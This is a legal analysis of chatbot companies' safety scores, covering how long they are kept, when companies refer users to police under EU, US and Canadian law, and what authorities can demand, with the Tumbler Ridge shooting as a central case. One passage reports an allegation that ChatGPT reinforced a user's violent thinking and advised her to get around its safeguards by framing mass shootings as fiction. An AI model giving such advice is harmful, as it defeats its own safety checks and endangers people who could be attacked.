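Germany's Federal Court of Justice has since read the ruling narrowly. heise online's *Credit data storage* describes a person who had paid three debts up to 21 months late. A Cologne court awarded the person €500 because SCHUFA had kept the entries after payment. The federal court overturned the award in December 2025 because SCHUFA had received the data from creditors, not from a public register. A company's own safety scores don't come from a public register either, so a German court would probably not apply the CJEU's time limit to them.

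The federal court accepted that credit agencies may use standard retention periods, such as three years after payment, or 18 months for a single debt paid quickly, but only if people can raise special circumstances. OLG Nürnberg's *Speicherfrist, Wirtschaftsauskunftei, Zahlungsstörung, Interessenabwägung, Löschungsinteresse, Scorewert, Berufungserfolg* (2025), issued five days later, shows how hard it is to establish such circumstances. The Nuremberg appeal court announced that it intended to dismiss the appeal of a man who had taken almost six years to settle a phone bill. He complained of being stigmatised as an unreliable debtor, but the court replied that everyone in his position has an interest in avoiding that stigma.

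Under this approach, a company could set one standard period for all safety scores, but it would have to consider requests for earlier deletion from users with unusual reasons. "I don't want to look dangerous" would probably fail, as a similar complaint did in Nuremberg. A published novel that contains the scene is a much stronger reason. Seven years also looks long compared with the German periods. Credit agencies there usually delete a real debt three years after it is paid, while a safety score may be a mistake that nobody can check any more.

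### Lawsuits and investigations

A company sometimes also has to keep data it would prefer to delete. In the United States, courts can order a party to a lawsuit to preserve possible evidence, a requirement lawyers call a legal hold. The largest example involving chatbots is from the copyright case The New York Times and other publishers brought against OpenAI.

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to have all ChatGPT output logs preserved. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused but asked whether OpenAI could separate or anonymise the chats that users had deleted. OpenAI did not commit to doing so. On 13 May, in *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang (2025) ordered the company to preserve and segregate all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order applied even if a user had asked for deletion or "numerous privacy laws and regulations" required it.

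In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Lightcap (2025), called the newspaper's demand an overreach that conflicted with the company's privacy promises. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most use through other companies' apps, but not the Enterprise and Edu plans or customers with a zero-retention agreement. OpenAI stored the logs in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access.

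For European users, the order conflicted with the right to erasure. The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU or member-state law, so an American order does not qualify. OpenAI could have relied on the exception for legal claims, since it was defending a lawsuit, but it would have had to argue that its defence required keeping billions of chats from people not involved in the case, which contradicted what it had told the American court.

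The parties then reached an agreement, and the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to preserve logs as of 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also agreed to keep preserving the logs of accounts linked to several dozen websites the publishers had named, wherever the users were.

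The order mentioned output logs but not safety scores. A legal hold like this can therefore reverse the novelist's problem, because the text survives but in a locked system closed to the reviewers who could use it to correct a flag. A hold also preserves private chats that others can then request. In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026), though these may not have come from the 2025 hold.

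For its own safety investigations, a company can keep data it would otherwise delete, even without a court order. Anthropic's *API and data retention* states that the company may store data to comply with the law or combat misuse, even under a zero-retention agreement. In Europe, a company still needs a legal ground to do this and should delete the data when the investigation ends. If a classifier's flag is enough to extend storage, a false alarm reduces the user's privacy even when nobody acts on it.

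### Deleting the account

Deleting an account does not reliably delete its scores. In *How to delete your account in the ChatGPT iOS app?*, OpenAI promises deletion within 30 days but says it may keep "a limited set of data" for longer where the law requires or permits it. The page does not specify whether that set includes flags or safety summaries. OpenAI also warns there that users can't open a new account with the old email address, which implies that it keeps some record of the address.

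OpenAI also removes a user's phone number 30 days after they delete their account, unless it had disabled the account for a violation. Keeping banned users' numbers longer makes sense as a way to stop people from evading bans, but it also affects people whom the company banned by mistake.

Anthropic's seven-year retention period for scores has no stated exception for closed accounts. Users in the EU should send a separate erasure request that names the scores, flags, notes and ban record. The company can refuse to erase a record only if it still has a valid reason to keep it. That reason may be weaker once the user has left, because the company no longer has to decide how to treat their next message.

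### The United Kingdom, California and Canada

The UK has kept the GDPR's storage limitation principle and right to erasure. California also bars businesses from keeping personal information longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed. But the state's right to deletion covers only information a business collected from the consumer. A company that deletes a chat at the user's request can therefore argue that it may keep the score, because it produced the score itself.

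Canadian law deals more directly with evidence being deleted too early. Under the federal privacy law for businesses, a company that uses personal information to make a decision about someone must keep that information long enough for the person to access it afterwards. Quebec requires companies to keep it for at least one year after the decision. If the company used the novelist's chat to decide on the ban, these rules cover both the chat and the score, but only for a limited period. A company that followed Anthropic's timetable would meet Quebec's minimum but could still have the score without the chat in year three.

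## When companies report users to the police

The company that closed the crime novelist's account could also send the note to the police in a referral, without waiting for a warrant or court order. If it later found that it had misjudged the novelist, it could restore the account but could not undo a police visit.

### Tumbler Ridge

In the best-known case, OpenAI did not tell the police when it flagged and banned a user's ChatGPT account in June 2025. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, was a teenager in British Columbia who had described scenarios involving gun violence. She opened a second account after the ban. On 10 February 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the secondary school, and then herself.

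In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town of Tumbler Ridge that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in San Francisco that month. In September, students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed 30 more, alleging that OpenAI made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). British Columbia's premier blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

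The province itself sued OpenAI and Altman on 21 September. According to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), the province wants damages for the cost of recovery, including a replacement school and mental health care. It also wants a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

OpenAI acknowledges the ban, the second account and the decision not to call the police. Most of the rest is disputed, and no court has ruled on it yet.

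| Allegation | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Safety staff recommended telling the police, and Altman and other leaders overruled them | The chats justified a ban but did not meet the higher bar for a referral. OpenAI denies that particular executives were involved |
| One call to the police could have prevented the attack | OpenAI had no legal duty to make the call |
| ChatGPT accepted and reinforced the user's violent thinking | The plaintiffs quote selectively. ChatGPT turned her down over 1,800 times and suggested professional help over 500 times |
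| Updates in autumn 2025 made violent content easier to get | She complained about the new version, and her use then fell by more than 90% |

The first allegation relies on whistleblowers who spoke to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's answers come partly from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) and partly from *오픈AI의 총기폭력 계정 정지, 신고는 안 했는데⋯* (정, 2026), a Korean lawyer's column on the case. The column points out that OpenAI set its own threshold for referrals. A case can fall below that threshold even if the law required the company to report it, so a court would have to decide whether the threshold was appropriate.

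The roughly 1,800 refusals help OpenAI defend how ChatGPT behaved. They may also help the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI should have reported the user to the police, because each refusal means that the software classified a request as unacceptable.

According to the US magazine Mother Jones, ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. If that is true, a real attacker used the crime novelist's honest explanation as a cover. A reviewer therefore can't dismiss a case just because the user mentions a novel. The reviewer has to read enough to see whether the chat develops characters and a plot or keeps returning to what would work in practice, which takes longer than a minute.

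### OpenAI's criteria

In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI said publicly that it might refer a case to the police if reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others. It was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

OpenAI's April 2026 statement on community safety still requires an "imminent and credible risk" of harm to others, but it is less strict about the evidence. The company calls its criteria flexible because a user who plans violence may never mention the target, means or timing in a chat. OpenAI also now says that it notifies the police when it finds such a risk, whereas before it said only that it may. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

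The looser criteria give inferences more weight. If a user names a school and a date, the company can pass on the threat itself. If the user names neither, a reviewer has to infer from tone, repetition and other signs that an attack is near, and the police mainly receive that assessment. The looser criteria should lead companies to report more people like Van Rootselaar, but also more harmless people. Stricter criteria might not protect novelists, though, because a fictional attack usually has a target, a weapon and a date.

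OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, or about two a day. In *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, Rijo (2026) points out that the company gave no figure for any earlier quarter, so the effect of the new criteria is unknown. OpenAI also did not disclose which countries or agencies received the reports, or how many led to arrests or charges. Without data on outcomes, readers cannot tell whether the referrals prevented attacks or, since most flags for rare dangers may be false, led to many pointless police visits.

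OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports as support. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida, and the other is about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. That puts his arrest around 20 June, so this referral probably isn't one of the 200.

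The man's lawyer says his client is not guilty and objects that OpenAI gave investigators only what he had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, the objection is serious, because an alarming message may be part of a role-play that the model helped develop, and an officer who sees only the user's messages can't tell. A fair referral would include the whole exchange around the flagged messages and identify which statements are the company's inferences.

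OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to publishing the number of bans or the number of referrals by country. The most useful figure would be the number of mistaken referrals, but OpenAI would need the police to tell it which referrals were mistaken.

OpenAI is also adding measures less severe than a police referral. According to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026), ChatGPT will be able to end a chat if someone appears to be fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats. A novelist who spends a week revising one murder scene could easily look fixated. But a pause would do far less harm than a referral, and it would give OpenAI time to read the chats carefully.

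### Alerts to parents

OpenAI lets parents link their account to their teenager's. If its systems and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, it may notify the parents by email, text message or push notification. Parents cannot read the conversations and receive only the information they need to help keep the teenager safe. OpenAI introduced these controls in autumn 2025, after it banned Van Rootselaar's first account.

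In July 2026, OpenAI extended its alerts for parents to cover violence. It will tell parents with linked accounts if it bans their teenager for breaking its rules on violence, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI will start notifying parents if their teen has been kicked off*.

Under the GDPR, the two types of alert may need different legal grounds. OpenAI's European policy cites vital interests for teen safety alerts, and that ground fits an alert about a teenager who may be about to take their own life. It fits an alert about a ban less well, because a teenager can break the rules on violence by writing a tasteless story that puts nobody in danger. For ban alerts, the company would probably have to rely on legitimate interests and weigh the parents' interest in knowing against the teenager's privacy.

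In most families that balance probably favours the parents, who are responsible for the child and can ask what happened. But a parent who learns of the ban without seeing the chat has to rely on the company's judgment. A teenager who was writing crime fiction would have to convince their parents of that, and could prove it only if they still had a copy of the chat. Some teenagers also have violent parents, who could punish them because of an alert. A reviewer who has read the conversation may spot that danger, which is a good reason not to send these alerts automatically.

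### Anthropic's two reports

Anthropic reported two Claude users to the police within about six weeks in 2026. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes both cases using press accounts of the police records.

On a Friday afternoon in August, a user claimed to have bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as the target. Anthropic banned the account and notified the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The user told a local newspaper that it was a joke, and the police had made no arrest by early September. More than three days is a long time if the company thought an attack was imminent, but it is not clear when a person first read the messages.

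In the second case, a woman in Florida told Claude early one Saturday that she would shoot up the county sheriff's office. The next night she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company reported them. Deputies arrested her, and she faces a felony charge. According to the sheriff, she told investigators that she used Claude as a diary.

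Both users allegedly named a real target and claimed to have a gun, so the case for calling the police was much stronger than it would be for the novelist. Brinsa criticizes Anthropic for not publishing who decides whether to report a user, how quickly, or by what threshold, but does not argue that the company should have stayed silent. OpenAI's published threshold is vague, but users know roughly what it is.

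### What EU law permits

In Europe, a company needs a legal basis under the GDPR before it reports a user to the police, and the two most relevant texts seem to contradict each other.

In Meta v Bundeskartellamt, the CJEU held that sharing information with the police to help fight crime cannot in principle be a legitimate interest of a private operator, because it is unrelated to the operator's economic and commercial activity. A company can process data for this purpose if a law requires it to.

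Recital 50 of the GDPR's preamble, by contrast, supports reporting. When a controller reports possible criminal acts or threats to public security and sends the relevant data to the authorities, this "should be regarded as being in the legitimate interest" of the controller. The recital covers reports made "in individual cases" or in several cases about the same act or threat, unless the controller has a binding duty of secrecy.

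A recital doesn't bind a court the way an article does, so if the two conflict, the judgment prevails. But they can be reconciled. Meta wanted to justify its general processing of users' data, whereas the recital concerns a report about a particular crime or threat. On that reading, a company cannot scan or store everyone's chats to supply the police, but it may report a threat it comes across while protecting its own service. The words "in principle" in the judgment allow for this exception.

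The reading is strongest when the threat involves the company itself. If a European user threatened a chatbot company's staff, as the user in San Francisco allegedly did, the company would be protecting its own people by reporting the user, and no court would call that unrelated to its business. A threat to a stranger is less closely connected to the business, although the company still has an interest in keeping its product from being used to kill someone.

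Vital interests is the safer legal basis for reporting an imminent threat to a stranger's life, since the danger should be concrete by the time the company refers the case. It would not cover a referral for fraud or for a vague remark about violence. In the UK, companies can rely on the "recognised legitimate interest" in preventing crime, so they don't have to resolve the conflict between the Meta judgment and the recital.

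### What EU law requires

Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the police or judicial authorities if it becomes aware of information giving rise to a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The crime may have happened already, be under way or be "likely to take place". The service must also provide all the relevant information it has. If the article applies, the company has a legal obligation to report, and the Meta judgment does not prevent it from doing so.

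Article 18 applies to a chatbot only if storing users' prompts and files makes the company a hosting service. That question is unsettled, and the right to a statement of reasons depends on it too. If the article does apply, its threshold is lower than OpenAI's, because it requires a suspicion that a crime is likely but does not mention imminence. A company that waited for an "imminent and credible risk" could therefore follow its own policy and still break EU law.

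In the novelist's case, the company's reviewer confirmed a note that the user "appears to be planning violence". If the company believes the note, it has a suspicion, so the mistaken inference can create a legal duty to call the police. The duty to supply all relevant information may help, because it should cover the chat and any signs that the text is fiction. An officer who receives the chapter along with the note has a fair chance of spotting the mistake.

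The Act's preamble adds that the Act does not provide a legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes. Article 18 therefore applies only to what a company already knows. A company can cite Article 18 to justify a referral, but not the scanning that led to it.

The article also requires the company to inform the authorities of the member state concerned or, if it cannot identify that state with reasonable certainty, those of the state where it is established, or Europol. A report about the novelist should not go through the FBI the way the report about the Brazilian farmer did. Sending it there would also transfer data outside the EU, which needs its own justification under the GDPR.

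Suicide is not a crime in EU countries, so Article 18 does not normally require a company to report a user who is only a danger to themselves.

National criminal law can also require everyone, including companies' employees, to report certain planned crimes. In Germany, a person who has credible information about a planned murder and fails to report it in time can commit an offence. French law has a similar rule for serious crimes that can still be prevented. These laws require more knowledge than a high score from an AI system provides, but a reviewer who has read a detailed plan may well have enough.

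### The AI Act's ban on crime prediction

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime, if the assessment is based solely on profiling or on personality traits and characteristics. The ban exempts systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

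Lawmakers were thinking mainly of predictive policing, and the preamble's examples include judging people by their nationality, place of residence or type of car. But under the European Commission's guidelines, the article can also cover private companies, for instance when they act on behalf of the police. Under the same guidelines, it does not cover a company that profiles customers in its ordinary business to protect its own interests, if any assessment of crime is accidental and secondary.

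Most safety review probably falls outside the ban. A classifier that scores a message for violence assesses the text, and the company uses it mainly to enforce its own rules. This is harder to argue for the risk rating used to decide whether a case goes to the police. The rating is meant to predict violence against other people, which is nearly always a crime, so its prediction of crime is neither accidental nor secondary.

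Whether such a rating is legal then depends on what it is based on. A message in which someone names a target and describes buying a weapon is a verifiable fact linked to a planned crime, if the plan is real. A rating based on a user's age, mood, hours of use and interest in past attacks is much closer to what the Act forbids. Adding a human reviewer does not automatically make that rating legal, because the exception requires objective facts as well as a human assessment.

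The novelist's note falls between these two examples. It is based on something the novelist really wrote, but it links that text to an imaginary crime. No court has decided such a case. A company could reduce its risk by requiring reviewers to identify a fact outside the model's assessment, such as a real person or place the user has threatened, before they report the user to the police.

### The United States

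US federal law permits some referrals and requires others. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally prohibits providers of certain communication and storage services from disclosing the contents of users' communications. A provider may still disclose them to the authorities if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving "danger of death or serious physical injury" requires disclosure without delay. A similar exception covers customer records, and neither requires the provider to report anything.

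It is unclear whether the Act covers chatbots, because Congress wrote it with services such as email in mind. OpenAI relied on the Act when it tried to keep Van Rootselaar's chats out of the public court file. On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley found that the company had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, but she did not rule that it doesn't apply. If later courts do, companies will have more freedom to report users in non-emergencies, limited mainly by state law and their own privacy promises.

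A model's note doesn't fit neatly under the Act. The company wrote it, so it isn't a communication from the user, but a detailed note can reveal most of what the user said.

A provider that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which forwards reports to the police. Providers do not have to search for this material, although many do. OpenAI's *Introducing the Child Safety Blueprint* (2026) describes the company's work with the center and the police on detection and reporting. In November, the company released a new detection tool (OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

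Proposals for reporting planned violence are often modelled on the duty to report child sexual abuse material, but the evidence is different. A company can identify a known abuse image by matching its digital fingerprint, and the image itself is illegal, whereas the evidence of planned violence is usually lawful text and a prediction about what the user will do. Child sex trafficking and enticement, which Congress added to the reporting duty in 2024, are more comparable to planned violence because a company may have to recognise them from a conversation.

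No general federal law requires a chatbot company to report a planned attack, so the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on negligence. Under American law, people usually have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's violence unless a special relationship exists. In Tarasoff v Regents (1976), the California Supreme Court recognised one between psychotherapists and patients. Under a later statute, California therapists can be liable for failing to protect others only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

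OpenAI argues that it has no such special duty. It makes a similar argument in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, and also claims that it could not have known what the attacker planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In the Canadian cases, it also argued that the claims belong in British Columbia, where many of the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). If the court agrees, an American ruling on the duty to warn may have to come from another case.

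### Canada

Canada's federal privacy law for businesses would have allowed OpenAI to report Van Rootselaar without consent if the facts met either of two exceptions. A company may disclose personal information to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. If the user is alive, the company must then tell them about the disclosure in writing without delay. A company may also disclose personal information to a government body on its own initiative if it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that has happened, is happening or is about to happen.

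The second exception suits most referrals better because it does not require the company to tell a suspect about the report. Both exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it. Privacy law therefore did not prevent OpenAI from making a report if it had reasonable grounds to believe an attack was coming, but it would not have justified a report based on a score alone.

The attack led to calls for a duty to disclose risks to the authorities. In May 2026, the federal privacy commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, asked what duty organisations should have, and said the question "may lead to some amendments" (Narcity's *OpenAI did not respect Canadian privacy laws in developing ChatGPT, probe finds*). The minister for artificial intelligence, Evan Solomon, wanted to consider information from OpenAI before acting. The order British Columbia is seeking could change OpenAI's practice sooner than a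 statute could, but it would bind only OpenAI.

### Should companies have a duty to warn?

Supporters of a duty to report can point out that the company may be the only one that knows of the danger, since usually nobody else sees the chat. Once a reviewer has found a credible plan to kill someone, a phone call is a small burden compared with the lives it might save. A ban alone doesn't remove the danger, as Van Rootselaar's second account shows. And if referrals are voluntary, the decision is left to a business that may worry about publicity, cost or losing users' trust.

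A duty to report could also protect companies. 정 writes that they currently risk a negligence claim if they stay silent and a privacy claim if they report. A clear rule, with protection for reports made in good faith, would reduce both risks.

Opponents make a strong argument that companies will report every doubtful case if the law punishes them for failing to report but not for reporting by mistake. Most people who write about violence never commit any, so the police would receive many reports about people like the novelist. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous, especially for someone in a mental health crisis, and false reports take up time that the police need for real threats.

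People may also stop confiding in chatbots. Someone frightened by their own violent thoughts might accept a chatbot's suggestion to see a doctor, but won't receive it if fear of the police keeps them from mentioning those thoughts. There is some evidence of this from therapy. In a 2014 study of American states, the economist Griffin Edwards estimated that mandatory duty-to-warn laws for therapists increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided the subject. This is one study of a different relationship, and it is hard to separate the effect of the laws from other differences between states, but it is a reason not to assume that more warnings mean fewer deaths.

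A third difficulty is that if a duty to report depends on what a company knows, a company that looks for danger takes on more liability than one that doesn't. 정 calls this a paradox. Lawmakers could avoid it by requiring large companies to scan private conversations, but that would be a much greater intrusion than requiring them to report what a reviewer has already found.

The case for a narrow duty to report seems stronger than the case for a broad duty or none. The duty would apply only after a trained person had read the conversation and found a credible threat to the life or safety of others, never on the basis of a score or a model's note alone. It should not require a named victim, since a threat against a school can be credible without one. A company that took reasonable care should not be liable for mistakenly reporting a user or mistakenly failing to report one.

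Such a duty would have made OpenAI apply a legal standard instead of its own, but it might not have prevented the attack in Tumbler Ridge. That depends on what the June 2025 chats contained and what the police would have done with them, and the courts have established neither.

Whatever the law requires, 정 advises companies to settle in advance who decides and how they assess a threat's specificity, target and timing. They should also record their reasons in a form nobody can alter later. In the novelist's case, that record would show whether the reviewer had considered that the attack was fictional before the company called the police.

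## What police and courts can demand

Police who suspect the crime novelist can order the company to hand over data without waiting for it to make a report, and a court can do the same in a private lawsuit. Investigators usually want the chats. Whether they can also get the score and the note depends on how the order describes the data and, in the United States, on the distinction Congress drew in 1986 between contents and records.

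*ChatGPT como testigo* (Racovsky, 2026) reports that The Washington Post found at least 12 American cases in two years involving chatbot histories. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) mentions investigations of arson, child exploitation, fraud and vandalism. Its examples concern the chats, not a company's judgment about them. No court seems to have ruled on a demand for a safety score, so the legal analysis has to rely on cases about other data.

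### Subpoena, court order and warrant

The Stored Communications Act limits what American authorities can demand from companies that carry or store people's communications. Its central provision, the U.S. Code's *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, sets three main levels of legal process.

| Process | What the police must show | What they can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually just relevance, without a judge's prior approval | A fixed list: name, address, phone or subscriber number, network address, session times, length and type of service, means of payment |
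| Court order | Specific facts that give reasonable grounds to think the data is relevant and material to a criminal investigation | Other records about the customer, but normally not the contents of communications |
| Warrant | Probable cause | Contents and records |

The list of records a subpoena can obtain doesn't include assessments of the customer. A subpoena under the Act can therefore reveal who the novelist is and when they used the chatbot, but not whether the company considered them dangerous.

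The warrant rule for contents has gaps. As written, the Stored Communications Act lets police obtain contents more than 180 days old with a subpoena or court order if they notify the customer, though they can sometimes delay the notice. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) notes that under some interpretations, police also don't need a warrant for content the user has already opened, and proposes a single warrant rule for all contents.

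These gaps have mattered less since 2010, when a federal appeals court held in United States v. Warshak that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of emails. Pfefferkorn (2026) reports in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* that OpenAI discloses content to US police only in response to a warrant or its equivalent. Pfefferkorn found the policy of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, more ambiguous because it mentions subpoenas, court orders and warrants together.

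Police can also require a company to preserve evidence for 90 days while they seek an order, and for another 90 if they ask again. They don't need a judge for this. Such a request could help the novelist if the company would otherwise delete the chat and keep only the score.

### Whether the Act covers chatbots

The Act applies to electronic communication services, which let people send and receive communications, and to remote computing services, which store or process data for the public. Pfefferkorn argues that AI companies are at least one of these. For over 20 years, courts have treated exchanges between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though one party is a computer. They have also treated search queries as contents, and a prompt is hard to distinguish from a search query.

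Pfefferkorn adds that a federal investigator relied on the Act in a warrant application for ChatGPT data, but acknowledges that the investigator may have copied the wording from a template. According to Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, a panel on the subject agreed that the Act probably covers many chatbots.

Safety review may take users' chats outside the protection of the rules on remote computing services. Those rules cover communications that a provider holds "solely" to store or process them for the customer, and only if the provider may not access the contents to provide other services. A company that reads chats to enforce its own policies, or trains models on them, arguably does more than store or process them for the customer. In 2024, a California appeal court accepted a similar argument about Snap and Meta, which use customers' content for their own business purposes.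 The state's supreme court agreed to review that decision.

In the Tumbler Ridge cases, Judge Corley left open whether the Act applies to ChatGPT. If a court holds that it doesn't, the Act's fixed list for subpoenas won't apply either. Police could then use an ordinary subpoena to ask for chats, scores and notes, unless the Constitution requires more.

### Contents or record

If the Act does apply, police need a warrant for the note when it counts as contents, but only a court order when it counts as a record about a customer. In the second case, police could learn that the novelist "appears to be planning violence" on weaker grounds than they would need to read the chapter, even though the judgment is more damaging than the text and more likely to be wrong.

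The Act's definition of contents includes any information concerning the "substance, purport, or meaning" of a communication. The note fits this definition well because it is an interpretation of what the chat means. The definition doesn't depend on who produced the information. Even a violence score of 0.87 on its own gives some information about the substance of the chat.

A prosecutor could reply by citing In re Zynga Privacy Litigation (2014), in which a federal appeals court limited "contents" to the message a person intends to convey, excluding data about the message's characteristics. The novelist didn't intend to convey a score or a plan to attack anyone. But that case concerned user IDs and web page addresses that a browser sends automatically. A safety model has to interpret the message to produce a score, so the score seems closer to contents.

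Other safety records vary in how much content they reveal. The date of a ban is a non-content record, but the reason for it may reveal what the user wrote. A harm rating for a whole account summarizes many communications, so it reveals a little about all of them. Companies' definitions don't settle which records count as content. In its report on government requests, Anthropic gives prompts and responses as examples of content but doesn't mention scores. A cautious company would insist on a warrant before disclosing anything its models wrote about a chat.

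This argument is weaker under some laws outside the federal system. California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which binds state and local police but not the FBI, generally requires a warrant for information about a communication, whether or not that information counts as contents. The UK's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 treats data associated with a communication as content if it reveals anything of the communication's meaning, and a safety score fits that description almost exactly. In Canada, police would normally need a general production order, which a judge or justice can grant if there are reasonable grounds to believe that someone has committed or will commit an offence.

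### The Fourth Amendment

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to conduct one. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Supreme Court developed in the 1970s in cases about bank records and dialled phone numbers, people lose this protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. A broad reading of the doctrine would remove this protection from every chat. In May 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that federal courts had apparently not yet decided whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in chatbot histories.

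The Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine a month later in Chatrie v. United States, a case about data on every phone near a robbery. The court held, by six votes to three, that police conduct a search when they obtain even two hours of Google's location data, according to WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026). The majority compared the data to emails and documents that users reasonably view as their own even when Google stores them. Chats fit that description well, though the ruling covers only location data. The Perkins Coie panel cautioned that a user might have a weaker claim to privacy if outside plug-ins can access the chat.

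A safety note is a worse fit, because users have never seen it and can hardly view it as their own. Carpenter v. United States (2018) helps the novelist more. There the U.S. Supreme Court protected phone companies' records of which masts a phone had connected to. The Court observed in Chatrie that most phone users don't know these records exist and would never try to retrieve them. It protected the records largely because they reveal so much about a person's life. By the same reasoning, a note that a user is suicidal deserves protection even though a company's software wrote it.

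### Flags on files that nobody has opened

The Fourth Amendment binds the government, not private companies. If a company searches a file and hands it over, the private search doctrine lets police repeat that search without a warrant, but not go beyond it. Courts disagree about how the doctrine applies when software found the file and no employee opened it.

In United States v. Ackerman (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email with a known child abuse image. An analyst at the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children then opened the email and all four attachments. The federal appeals court in Denver held that the center had acted as part of the government, or at least as its agent, and had searched more than AOL had.

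In *United States v. Wilson* (Berzon, 2021), the federal appeals court for the western states went further. Google's software had matched four of Wilson's email attachments with images its employees had already seen. Nobody at Google or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children opened Wilson's copies. A police officer opened them without a warrant, then described the images in a warrant application. The court held that the officer had exceeded Google's search, both by learning new and critical information and by viewing files that nobody else had viewed. It vacated Wilson's conviction.

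A California state court had already reached the opposite result about the same search. Federal appeals courts in *Reddick* (2018) and *Miller* (2020) also sided with the police, reasoning that a match made it nearly certain what the officer would see. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit rejected that use of the private search doctrine, as the court in *Wilson* had, but upheld the conviction because the police had acted in good faith.

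A safety flag gives police a weaker argument than an image match does. A match means that someone has already seen an apparently identical image, whereas a classifier's score is a prediction about text that perhaps nobody but the person who wrote it has read. Even courts that treat a match as nearly certain would have difficulty treating a score of 0.87 the same way.

A detailed note is a harder case because the government could argue that the model has already processed and described the whole chat, so an officer who reads the chat learns little. But the officer learns whether the description is true, and that kind of new information mattered in *Wilson*. Google's report in that case also labeled what the images showed, and the label didn't justify opening them.

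If a reviewer has read the relevant messages before the company reports a user, police can probably read those messages without a warrant, but not the rest of the account. The company should therefore record exactly what the reviewer opened. In the novelist's case, the reviewer may have opened only the note and a few messages.

A legal duty to scan chats could make prosecution harder. A company that searches because the government requires it may count as a government agent, and the Fourth Amendment would then apply to its search. Congress avoided this problem for child abuse images by requiring providers to report the images they find but not to look for them. If a law required companies to scan chats for planned violence, courts might exclude the evidence the companies found.

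### A score as probable cause

The Supreme Court described probable cause in Illinois v. Gates (1983) as a "fair probability" of finding evidence of a crime. A score of 0.87 rates the text, not the chance that the writer is planning an attack, though a judge may read it as a high probability. In the invented example of a chatbot with 100 million users, that chance was about 8% even after human reviewers had confirmed the flag. Courts have refused to set a percentage for probable cause, but 8% would be a weak basis for searching someone's home.

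The best precedent for the police may be Florida v. Harris (2013), a case about a drug-detection dog. The court held that a dog's alert can establish probable cause if the dog has performed reliably in controlled tests, although the defendant can challenge that evidence. A prosecutor could present a classifier's test results in the same way. But test sets usually contain a much higher proportion of true cases than ordinary chats do, so a classifier that tests well can still be wrong about a large share of the chats it flags.

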